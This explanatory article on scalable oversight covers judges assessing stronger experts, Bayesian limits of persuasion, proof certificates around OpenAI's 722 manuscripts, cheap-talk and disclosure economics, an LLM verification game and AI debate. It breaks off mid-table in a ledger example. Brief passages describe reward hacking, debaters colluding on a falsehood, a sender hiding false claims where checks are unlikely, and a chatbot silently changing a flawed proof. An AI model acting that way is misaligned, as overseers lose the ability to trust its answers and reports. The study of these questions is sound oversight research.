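# How a weak judge can come to believe a stronger expert: debate, recursive oversight and claims that cannot be checked

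## What does it mean that a judge cannot check an expert's claim?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can keep supervising AI systems accurately once those systems are more capable than their supervisors. Its central problem is much older than AI. A *judge* has to decide whether to accept a claim from an *expert*, who knows more or can do more and may gain if the judge accepts it. Patients are in the judge's position with surgeons, as jurors are with forensic witnesses. The judge and the expert may each be a person or an AI system.

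### Missing evidence and missing skill

Suppose a garage phones a car owner to say that her brake pads need replacing. She cannot see the pads, but if someone handed her one with a ruler and told her the minimum thickness, she could tell whether the garage was right. She faces a *hidden-evidence gap*, meaning that she could assess the decisive evidence but has not seen it.

Suppose instead that the garage blames the engine's control unit and emails her the complete diagnostic log. She now has every number the mechanic has, but she still cannot tell a failing unit from a loose connector, and a longer log would not help. This is a *capability gap*, where the judge sees all the evidence but lacks the skill or time to assess it.

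Experimenters can deliberately create either gap, in information or in ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges some questions about an article that only the stronger systems arguing before them could read and quote from. On other questions, in mathematics, logic and science, the judge and the arguers had the same information and differed only in ability. Earlier experiments had relied mostly on articles hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues consider that too narrow a test, because people and superhuman systems will probably continue to differ in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents.

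Whichever gap she faces, the car owner has good reason to believe the garage only if two conditions hold. The first is *informability*, which means that some message would let her tell the true claim from the false one with the time and ability she has. The second is *credibility*, which means she has reason to think that, if the claim were false, the garage would probably not have sent the message she got, or the message would not have survived scrutiny.

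Either can hold while the other fails. With the brake pads, informability holds, because the pad and the ruler would settle the matter. What she actually gets is a phone call, though, and a garage that earns its living from repairs might make the same call about perfectly good pads. With the control unit it can go the other way. Perhaps no explanation that fits into her afternoon would let her judge the log. But suppose the diagnosis comes from an inspection station that sells no repairs, and that a second station retests a share of its reports and publishes the mistakes. She learns nothing about engines and still has fair grounds for belief, since a false report would have earned the station nothing and might well have come to light. (How much an expert with a stake in the answer can still convey is a question that economists have modelled in detail.)

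The two conditions overlap slightly, since one could count the inspector's stamp as a message that lets her tell true from false. It is more useful to reserve informability for messages about the matter itself, such as the pad or the log, and credibility for facts about how a message reached her.

### What a convincing argument is worth as evidence

Suppose Bob tells Alice that the sky is cloudy, and Alice has no window. Deliberati's *Informativeness and Persuasiveness*, an essay on argument between Bayesian reasoners (people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability), points out that Alice's only direct evidence is that Bob said so. How much she should revise her belief depends on how much more likely Bob was to say this if the sky was cloudy than if it was clear. The essay applies the same approach to someone who changes her mind about a maths problem after seeing it solved.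 The solution already followed from what she believed, but her change of mind can be modelled as if she had received new information. The same calculation therefore covers both a judge who lacks an observation and one who has not worked out what her own beliefs imply.

A judge starts out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true. The expert can produce a convincing argument 90% of the time, whether the expert is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 such claims, 500 are true and 500 are false, and the judge hears a convincing argument for 450 of each. After hearing one, she should put the chance that the claim is true at 450 out of 900, which is still 50%, so the argument gave her no evidence, however powerful it felt. If the expert were more eloquent and could produce a convincing argument 99% of the time in both cases, the answer would still be 50%.

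Now add some process that exposes 70% of the false arguments. It might be an opponent, a second inspector or a machine check. Of the 450 convincing false arguments, 315 fall and 135 get through. All 450 true ones get through. A judge who hears an argument that nobody has exposed should now be at 450 out of 585, or about 77%. In the form of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of hearing an unexposed argument if true ÷ chance if false) = 1 × (0.90 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 3.3

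She has not become any better at assessing the argument. All that has changed is how often a false one reaches her intact.

For the judge in the example to reach 95% confidence from an even start, the process must expose about 95% of the false arguments. If she starts at 10%, the process that exposes 70% of them raises her confidence to only 27%. If she starts even but that process also wrongly discredits a fifth of the true arguments, her confidence reaches 73% instead of 77%. She also has to know the exposure rate, or at least a lower bound on it. A rate measured on honest mistakes may be far too high for an expert who has learned which mistakes the process misses.

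Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system answers. Clarifying questions may be useful, but they do not count. Their example is an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any clashes. If she picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, she has at least a 1/J chance of detecting that a schedule has a clash. This guarantee is often weak. With a hundred requirements and a single clash, checking twenty different requirements chosen at random finds the clash one time in five.

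Some tasks are easier to check. Freivalds' test, which Zhang and colleagues also use, checks a matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector. It detects a wrong product at least half the time, with a fraction of the work of redoing the multiplication. A wrong product has at most a 1-in-32 chance of passing five times. But a person carries out these checks and can make mistakes, so each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

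### Why the training of AI systems depends on the judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training rewards the model according to their judgements. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with an AI judge. Both methods reward whatever the judge approves, so they reward the intended behaviour only when the judge is right.

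If such a training run gives one unit of reward for each argument that convinces the judge, then with the numbers from the example, true and false answers both earn 0.9 on average, and the reward does not favour the truth. If convincing falsehoods are easier to produce than correct solutions, as they may well be on hard problems, training favours false answers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the intended task. With the 70% process, and no reward for an exposed argument, a false answer earns 0.27 on average and a true one 0.9, so a process that gives the judge grounds for belief also changes what training reinforces.

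Research on this problem often uses two procedures. In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge and are rewarded for winning. In *consultancy*, which serves mainly as a comparison, one AI system argues for one answer with no opponent. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the consultant argued for the correct answer in half the runs and for the incorrect one in the other half, and the judge could question it. They meant this to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The even split gives the judge the same even odds that the worked example starts with. Debate adds an opponent that wins by finding the fault in an argument, and the hope is that it will show that fault to the judge.

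### The 722 manuscripts

Professional mathematicians found themselves in the car owner's position after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released results from an internal model it had not made public. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. Anyone could download and read the full arguments, so the gap was almost wholly one of capability, if capability includes time. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

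Such readers had help with part of the release, which came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which one can write a proof so explicitly that a computer can check each step. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. By late November, about 42% of the main results had them, according to the repository figure in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative had earlier said about half were published without full verification. The two figures may not count the same thing, but by either one, roughly half of the results rested on the written argument alone.

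Also, only some of the results came with a formal verification. One that did was the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The computer scientist Aaronson noted its Lean certificate in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the day after the release. Formal verification seemed rarer in number theory. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his field; Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal verification. OpenAI had done better in August, when it published ten results with a machine-checkable proof for every one, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the software company noze.

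A person who cannot follow a line of the paper can still use the certificate by running the checker, or by relying on the many people who can run it. If the code compiles, with no placeholder for a missing step and no extra axioms, then the theorem as written in Lean is true. In the terms of the worked example, the exposure rate for a false formal theorem is close to 100%, barring a bug in Lean itself. She does not need to trust OpenAI or understand the proof. Aaronson thought that nearly all of the proofs, including the Unique Games one, were not yet understood by any human.

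She must still find out whether the formal theorem is the one that OpenAI announced. A dispute over another OpenAI result, which was not among the 722, shows what can go wrong. On 26 October the company claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underneath particle physics, exists in the strict sense that mathematicians require. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code with an assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, one critic's polemical blog post, argues that the code establishes only "weak existence", in which a limit exists but nobody has shown that it has the required properties. According to the post, the official description of the prize problem expressly rules this out as a solution to the existence part. The post does not dispute the steps of the proof, so running Lean again could not answer its objection. That takes somebody who knows the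 field well enough to judge what the theorem amounts to.

A certificate also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When a user asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned code that compiled, but the chatbot had replaced the wrong factors with the correct ones without saying so.

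They then compared OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper states a bound that uses four additional derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses five and so is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who plans to build on that lemma, even if a judge who wants to know only whether the theorem holds can ignore it.

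Checking of the 722 led to corrections within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and carried over into the two that depended on it, and it also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The difference matters because a judge who relies on the unformalised papers is relying on one or other of those processes to expose false claims.

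The three withdrawals in 722 count only the errors found first, so they do not give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His concern is with the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed. The arithmetic above makes this a reasonable request, since a reader needs some idea of how often the model is right to choose a starting probability. Asking another AI system does not solve the problem. When the writer in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about the results, it called at least one of the best-known "a serious hallucination", but nobody has measured how often it would say the same of a correct proof that it could not follow.

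Seven weeks after the release, some of the most prominent claims were still unresolved. One was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim found that it had simplified his own work. But according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, the proof had not been verified, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it.

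## When can an uninformed audience learn from an expert with a stake in the answer?

OpenAI stood to gain if mathematicians accepted its manuscripts, just as the garage gains when the car owner pays for a repair. Since the early 1980s economists have modelled how much a listener can learn from an expert with such a stake. They find that it depends mostly on whether the listener can check anything the expert says, and on how much the expert loses by making a false statement. Philosophers have asked what evidence a listener could use to choose between experts who disagree.

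### Talk that nobody can check

Suppose the car needs between nothing and $1,000 of work, every amount is equally likely, and only the garage knows the figure. The owner wants to authorise exactly the work the car needs, but the garage wants her to authorise $50 more. She can't check what the garage tells her, and its claim affects the garage only by changing how much she authorises. Economists call this *cheap talk*, and the standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

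An exact quote cannot work here. If the owner took quotes at face value, the garage would add $50 to each. If she knocked off $50, it would add $100. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the expert in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in.

With a bias of $50, the garage can use three messages. It can call the job small (up to about $133), medium (from there to about $467) or big. The owner authorises the middle of the interval she hears, which is $67, $300 or $733. A garage with a $300 job would like $350, but the messages are so vague that it could get more than $300 only by calling the job big. It would then get $733, which is much further from $350 than $300 is, so it honestly calls the job medium.

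The cut points follow from one requirement. At each cut point the garage must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If the job is worth $133, for example, it would like $183, which is exactly halfway between $67 and $300. Now let the whole range run from 0 to 1 and call the bias b. The indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals fill the range when

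NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L must be positive, so the number of messages N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so there can be at most three messages. With three, the intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533.

Even this vague talk reduces the owner's typical error (the root mean square) from about $289 to about $126. If the garage's bias were only $10, it could use seven messages, but if the bias were $250 or more, she would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel found that the listener does better as her preferences and the expert's become more similar, provided the two settle on the most informative equilibrium. They may not, because there is always another equilibrium in which she ignores the garage and it has no reason to say anything useful.

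This garage shares most of the owner's interests. But an expert who wants a yes whether or not the claim is true has no reason to speak differently when it is false, so the owner learns nothing from that expert's cheap talk.

### Why silence can give a bad product away

At the other extreme, an expert can keep quiet but cannot lie, because anyone can verify the expert's statements afterwards. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may write the exact number on a box, write a minimum or leave the label blank. A buyer who sees a blank label should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have done better to write "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

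Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sellers with 100 apples disclose the number, which lowers the average number of apples in the unlabelled boxes. That gives sellers with 99 a reason to disclose, and so on down. The result depends on the buyer assuming the worst about any seller who doesn't disclose. It doesn't depend on competition or reputation, because Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

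Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything. Milgrom points out that this relies on the strong assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know".

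Suppose instead that half of the apple sellers have never counted their apples, and a buyer cannot tell which half. A seller who has counted twenty can now stay silent and be mistaken for one who hasn't counted. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) analysed this kind of case. If every number of apples is equally likely, sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 stay silent, because an unlabelled box sells for the price of 41 apples. Even if nine sellers in ten have counted, those with fewer than about 24 stay silent.

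People also seem to be less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, much like a judge who is short of time. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she heard. Suppose a car has ten inspection grades out of 100 and she has time for two. If he shows her a 92 and an 88, she can infer that the other eight are at most 88. But she can't tell whether those eight are all 87 or all 30, even though he has told no lies and she has been as suspicious as she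 reasonably can be.

Some claims take too much work to explain or verify, and for these Grossman suggests that the expert guarantee the outcome instead. A doctor, he remarks, might have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain what he has contributed to the study of ulcers. But the patient can tell whether her own illness comes back, and the doctor can promise to pay her if it does.

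A full warranty on a used car protects a buyer who can't judge the car's quality, because it leaves her equally well off whether or not the car breaks down. Suppose the dealer offers to cut the cover by $1,000 and the price by $200. The dealer gains only if the chance of a breakdown is above 20%, in which case the cover she gives up is worth more than $200, so she should refuse. Grossman shows that the same reasoning rules out every partial warranty, so dealers end up offering full cover whatever the quality of their cars.

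The buyer in this equilibrium never finds out whether the car is good, but she loses nothing by not knowing. The argument requires that both sides can observe the outcome that triggers the warranty, that the buyer cannot cause it herself, and that the dealer will still be able to pay. A warranty does not protect against a false claim whose consequences nobody would notice.

### When a rival can replace suspicion

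An unsuspecting car owner infers nothing from a garage's silence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between interested parties could make up for this lack of suspicion. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition is that one of the parties must want the truth known, whatever it is.

A car owner might hear from a garage that wants her to repair her car and a dealer that wants her to scrap it and buy another. Both know everything about the car and can prove what they know. The garage will tell her if the gearbox is sound, and the dealer will tell her if the chassis is rusty. She can take everything they say at face value and still learn every fact that matters, because each one helps either the garage or the dealer.

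If the owner hears from a second garage instead of the dealer, neither garage gains by mentioning a recall under which the manufacturer would fix the fault for free. A shrewd owner might wonder why nobody had brought up recalls, but a naive one would pay for the repair.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties is not generally enough for a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But competition can reduce or even remove her need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. A sophisticated decision maker who knows which variables matter and what the parties want, like Grossman's buyer, may not need competition. In other settings, a decision maker needs both competition and scepticism.

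AI debaters have opposed interests by design, since only one can win. But Milgrom and Roberts also assume that the decision maker can verify the information the parties supply. If a judge cannot follow the proof of a fact, having a debater who wants to reveal it does not help her.

### Debate before a listener with time for two arguments

The naive owner in that example can listen to everything, but the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001) can hear only two arguments. Her decision depends on five independent, equally weighted aspects, each of which favours one of two debaters, here called Ann and Ben. She wants to side with whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five aspects, but each can reveal only those that favour their own side, and neither can lie. There are 32 possible combinations of aspects, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead a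 procedure to the wrong decision, with a coin toss counting as half an error.

Suppose only Ann speaks and she has to reveal two aspects. If the listener accepts any two, she wins wrongly in all ten cases where she has exactly two. The listener can do better by insisting that both come from the group 1, 2, 3 or both from the group 4, 5. Anyone with three aspects must have two in the same group, so Ann always wins when she should. She wins wrongly only if she has exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. That makes four errors, and no rule for a single speaker makes fewer.

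Letting Ann and Ben each reveal one aspect at the same time is worse, because even the best such procedure makes five errors. Adding an opponent therefore does not automatically improve on having one speaker face a well-chosen rule.

If Ann speaks first and Ben replies, the listener can get the number of errors down to three, which is the minimum for any of these procedures. She does it by accepting only certain replies:

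| Ann reveals | Ben wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Ann wins wrongly when she has only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, because Ben lacks the reply he needs. She loses wrongly when she has 1, 3 and 5, because Ben has 2 and 4 and can answer any of her openings. If all 32 cases are equally likely, the listener decides wrongly 9.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% under the best single-speaker rule and 15.6% under the best simultaneous rule.

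Although every aspect carries the same weight, the rule lets the listener learn from Ben's choice of reply. Suppose Ann opens with 1 and Ben replies with 3. Each has shown one aspect in their favour. But Ben knows that only 2 would have won him the debate, so the listener can infer that 2 also favours Ann. Ann now has two aspects and Ben has one. Three of the four ways in which 4 and 5 could fall give Ann her majority, so the listener should think it 75% likely that Ann is right. Had Ben replied with 2, the probability would have been 20%, because Ann would have opened differently if she had held an argument he couldn't answer.

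This is why the force of a reply depends on what it answers. The listener learns from the fact Ben revealed and from his failure to give a better reply. In the table, neither 1 nor 3 answers the other, so Ann wins either exchange. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal procedure in their model contains such a pair.

They also asked students in Tel Aviv about replies of this kind. In one question, an opponent has shown that education has got worse in Bangkok, and the student can answer with evidence that it has improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of a group of 62 chose Brussels. The students may have assumed that neighbouring cities resemble each other, so another question was about expert reports on which of two television channels was better on each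 weekday. To answer a report about Tuesday, 69% of 58 students preferred Wednesday's report to Thursday's, although both reports favoured the student's side.

Glazer and Rubinstein think this apparent fallacy may reflect a sensible convention, in which listeners assume that a debater who skips the obvious reply doesn't have it. They acknowledge that this intuition needs more experimental testing. Such a convention can also work poorly. In their model, a rule that Far Eastern cities count as answers only to each other, and likewise for cities elsewhere, produces seven errors, more than the best single-speaker rule.

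Near the end of the paper, Glazer and Rubinstein mention a procedure that makes no errors. Ann names three aspects that she claims are on her side, and Ben wins if and only if he can show that one of them is on his. The listener checks a single fact. They leave this procedure out of their comparison because Ann makes assertions instead of revealing facts, and they wanted to study how arguments relate to counterarguments. The procedure works because Ben knows which of her claims is false and the listener can recognise the evidence once he produces it. AI debate depends on a similar step, in which one debater points out a false claim and the judge recognises the evidence against it.

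### Deciding whom to believe

Political scientists have studied this problem in voters, who act on advice from politicians and interest groups whose claims they rarely have time to investigate. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and McCubbins argue that a speaker can persuade such a listener only if the listener believes that the speaker knows something she doesn't and has reason to share it truthfully. Without external constraints on the speaker, the listener has to believe that their interests are aligned. External forces can replace shared interests if she thinks that someone is likely to verify the statement or that the speaker faces a penalty for lying, or if she sees the speaker spend money or effort that would make sense only if the matter were important.

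The size of these forces matters. Suppose an unnecessary repair earns the garage $300, and a trade body inspects one job in ten. If the fine for cheating is $2,000, the expected fine is $200, so cheating is still profitable. A $4,000 fine raises the expected fine to $400 and makes cheating unprofitable. The owner doesn't need to know the garage's character, but she needs a fair idea of both its gain from cheating and the expected fine.

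In Lupia and McCubbins's account, persuasion depends on what the listener believes about the speaker, and those beliefs may be wrong. A speaker who only seems to share her interests can therefore deceive her. She can learn from the speaker only if he actually has the knowledge and the incentive to be truthful. In Grossman's model, by contrast, the buyer learns the truth by assuming that the seller would mislead her if he could.

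None of this helps much when two experts both appear knowledgeable and contradict each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up that case in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
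- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true or how well they support its conclusion. Goldman suggests that the novice may still learn something indirectly from how two experts argue. If one keeps rebutting the other's points and the other has no answer, this may be a sign that the first knows the subject better.

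One objection is that novices can mistake skill in argument for expertise, and Goldman accepts much of it. A practised debater or a well-coached witness may answer quickly and smoothly without knowing more, and he considers this kind of evidence delicate to use. A novice also cannot always tell a rebuttal from a reply that merely sounds like one. If an expert has trained to win over audiences, a win is poor evidence that the expert is right, because such an expert may win nearly as often when wrong.

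Agreement among experts has a different weakness, because the experts may not have reached their answers independently. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at first. If they independently reach the same answer, it has about a 93% chance of being right, but if two of them only repeat what the third told them, the chance is still 70%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would agree with him just as readily if he were wrong. Several copies of one AI model could similarly agree because they share the model's errors.

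A novice who relies on credentials still has to judge whether to trust whoever awards them. Evidence of bias helps her choose between two experts if only one has a stake, but not if both are paid to win. Goldman is more hopeful about track records, because a novice may later be able to check a claim that she cannot assess today. She cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next solar eclipse, but she can see whether it happens at the predicted time. After enough successful predictions, she has reason to trust calculations that she will never understand. This requires somebody to record the failures as well as the successes, and Andrew Sutherland asked OpenAI to publish such a record.

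Michael Huemer doubts that novices should weigh the arguments themselves. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) he compares three ways to approach a controversial public question: find out what most experts think and accept it, study the arguments and judge for oneself, or suspend judgement. Experts generally have more knowledge and time than a novice, and often more ability. If they largely agree, he argues, she is more likely to be right by accepting their view than by relying on her own assessment. If they disagree, he argues that she should suspend judgement, because people better placed than she is have studied the arguments and reached different answers, and she has little reason to think her own study will go better.

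Suppose the expert consensus on some kind of question is right 80% of the time, a novice's own assessment is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two conflict, the consensus is still right about 73% of the time, so the novice should defer to it, though with somewhat less confidence. Her own assessment shouldn't decide the matter, but it is still informative, because when it agrees with the consensus, the probability that the consensus is right rises to 86%.

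Huemer's advice works only if a body of experts exists, a novice can identify it, and its members have not simply copied one another. She would probably need Goldman's other evidence to establish these conditions. Huemer's advice also offers little guidance on a new result that no human expert has worked through, where it would presumably be to wait.

### AI agents with a limited budget for checking

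Most real claims fall somewhere between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. An employer can easily check a job applicant's work permit but not her teamwork. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a game called MixTalk to test how language models deal with this mixture. One model, the sender, plays a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It sees the true values of 12 or 24 attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. It then sends a list of claims, which may omit or misstate attributes, and a short statement supporting its case.

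A second model, the receiver, has to estimate every attribute. It has tools for checking half of them, but some of the tools are unreliable. Depending on the version of the game, it may run two to four checks when there are 12 attributes and three to eight when there are 24. The receiver earns points for accuracy and loses points for each check. The sender loses points for each claim. It earns points on some attributes when the receiver's estimate is accurate and on others when the estimate is high. If a perfectly reliable tool contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender loses all its points for persuasion in that round.

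Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing. None of the five was near the frontier by late 2026. The receivers' scores were:

| Receiver | Accuracy, 12 attributes | Cost of checks | Payoff | Accuracy, 24 attributes | Cost of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
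| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

A receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus the cost of its checks. The receivers were almost equally accurate, so their payoffs differed mainly because of how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini was almost as well informed as the others, but its payoff was far lower because it spent two to four times as much.

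The receivers also made mistakes about whom to believe. GPT-5-mini rejected true claims on attributes that carried 22% of the weight in its score, and Gemini did so on attributes that carried 11% to 13%. In the games with 24 attributes, senders left out attributes carrying between 50% and 77% of the weight in their own scores. As receivers, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated the missing values, on average, almost exactly as they would have before hearing anything, whereas the buyer in Grossman's model would have assumed the worst. Some of this leniency was justified, since a sender who pays for every claim may leave out a good attribute to save the cost.

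To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game between a Grok sender and a GPT-5-mini receiver under two other sets of rules. When the sender could claim anything and the receiver could check nothing, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically learned the true value of any attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable attributes. The receiver was most accurate under these disclosure rules and least accurate when there were no checks. These changes were in the directions that economic theory predicts, although the receivers inferred less from the sender's silence than the theory predicts.

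Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers, though five models are too few to establish a general trade-off. In their pairwise ratings, Kimi ranked second as a sender and fourth as a receiver, and Gemini ranked fourth as a sender and first as a receiver, but GPT-4.1-mini ranked last in both roles.

Changing only the prompt improved the Grok receiver's results. The new prompt gave the rates at which the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and it capped spending at 25% above their average. With 24 attributes, Grok's checking costs fell by 18.7% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. With 12 attributes, the payoff rose by only 0.8%. This test reused the senders' original messages, so the senders could not adapt. A sender that knew which claims would probably go unchecked could make its false claims among those.

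## How does debate turn a large claim into one the judge can check?

Glazer and Rubinstein's error-free procedure worked because Ann made only three claims and the listener could recognise the evidence against any of them. A set of accounts or a long proof contains thousands of claims, and the judge may be unable to assess most of them. In AI debate, the debaters split a disputed claim into smaller ones, choose one of those and split it again, until they reach one small enough for the judge to check.

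### The rules of the game

The proposal comes from three researchers then at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The debaters receive opposite rewards, so whatever one gains the other loses.

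The judge might be told to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters can be two copies of one AI system that learns by playing against itself, as Go and chess programs have done. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the debate. Games like the one in step 5 are called *zero-sum*. If some verdicts rewarded both debaters, they could gain by agreeing on the same falsehood.

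Neither debater has to lie. They choose their own answers, and they may choose the same one. (Experimenters usually assign one side a wrong answer, because they want to measure how often it wins.)

In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and of Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate shouldn't stop just because the judge feels sure. It ends when one side does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

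Alice is not allowed to switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the debate. She loses because Bali was a sufficient rebuttal to Alaska, even if Hawaii would have been better than both. A stronger Alice would have proposed Hawaii at the start.

### One path through the tree

If each debater had ten sensible statements to choose from at each turn, a debate of six statements could go a million different ways. Together these possible debates form a tree that branches at each statement. The full case for an answer is the whole tree, since it includes a response to every objection and to every objection to that response. The judge reads only one path through the tree, from the first statement to the last.

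One path can be enough because Bob chooses where it goes. If Alice's answer is right, she has a reply to anything he could say. He wants to win, so he raises the objection he thinks she is least able to meet. If she meets it, his other objections would probably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a game of Go between two strong players. A novice cannot evaluate the opening move, because its value depends on every way the game could continue. But the novice can count the score at the end, which gives some evidence about which player's moves were better.

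For this to work, one successful objection has to be enough to win. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponents' arguments unanswered, but in AI debate Bob can win by refuting one of Alice's ten arguments, even if the other nine are good. That seems unfair when Alice's case rests on many weak pieces of evidence and losing any one of them would do it little damage. Irving and colleagues suggest that she should state how confident she is in each piece, so that Bob can attack it only if she has overstated it. One player can summarise the evidence, and the other can challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

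### Adding up a million numbers

Suppose a ledger lists a million payments, and the judge can add two numbers or look up an entry but has no time to do more. Alice claims the payments total $50,000,700, but the true total is $50,000,000. The rules require her to state the sum of each half of the ledger, and Bob picks the half he disputes. She then does the same for that half.

| Entries in dispute | Alice's sums for the two halves | True sums | Bob disputes |
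|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 24,900,000 and 25,100,700 | 24,900,000 and 25,100,000 | the second half |
| 500,001 to 1,000,000 | 12,600,700 and 12,500,000 | 12,600,000 and 12,500,000 | the first half |
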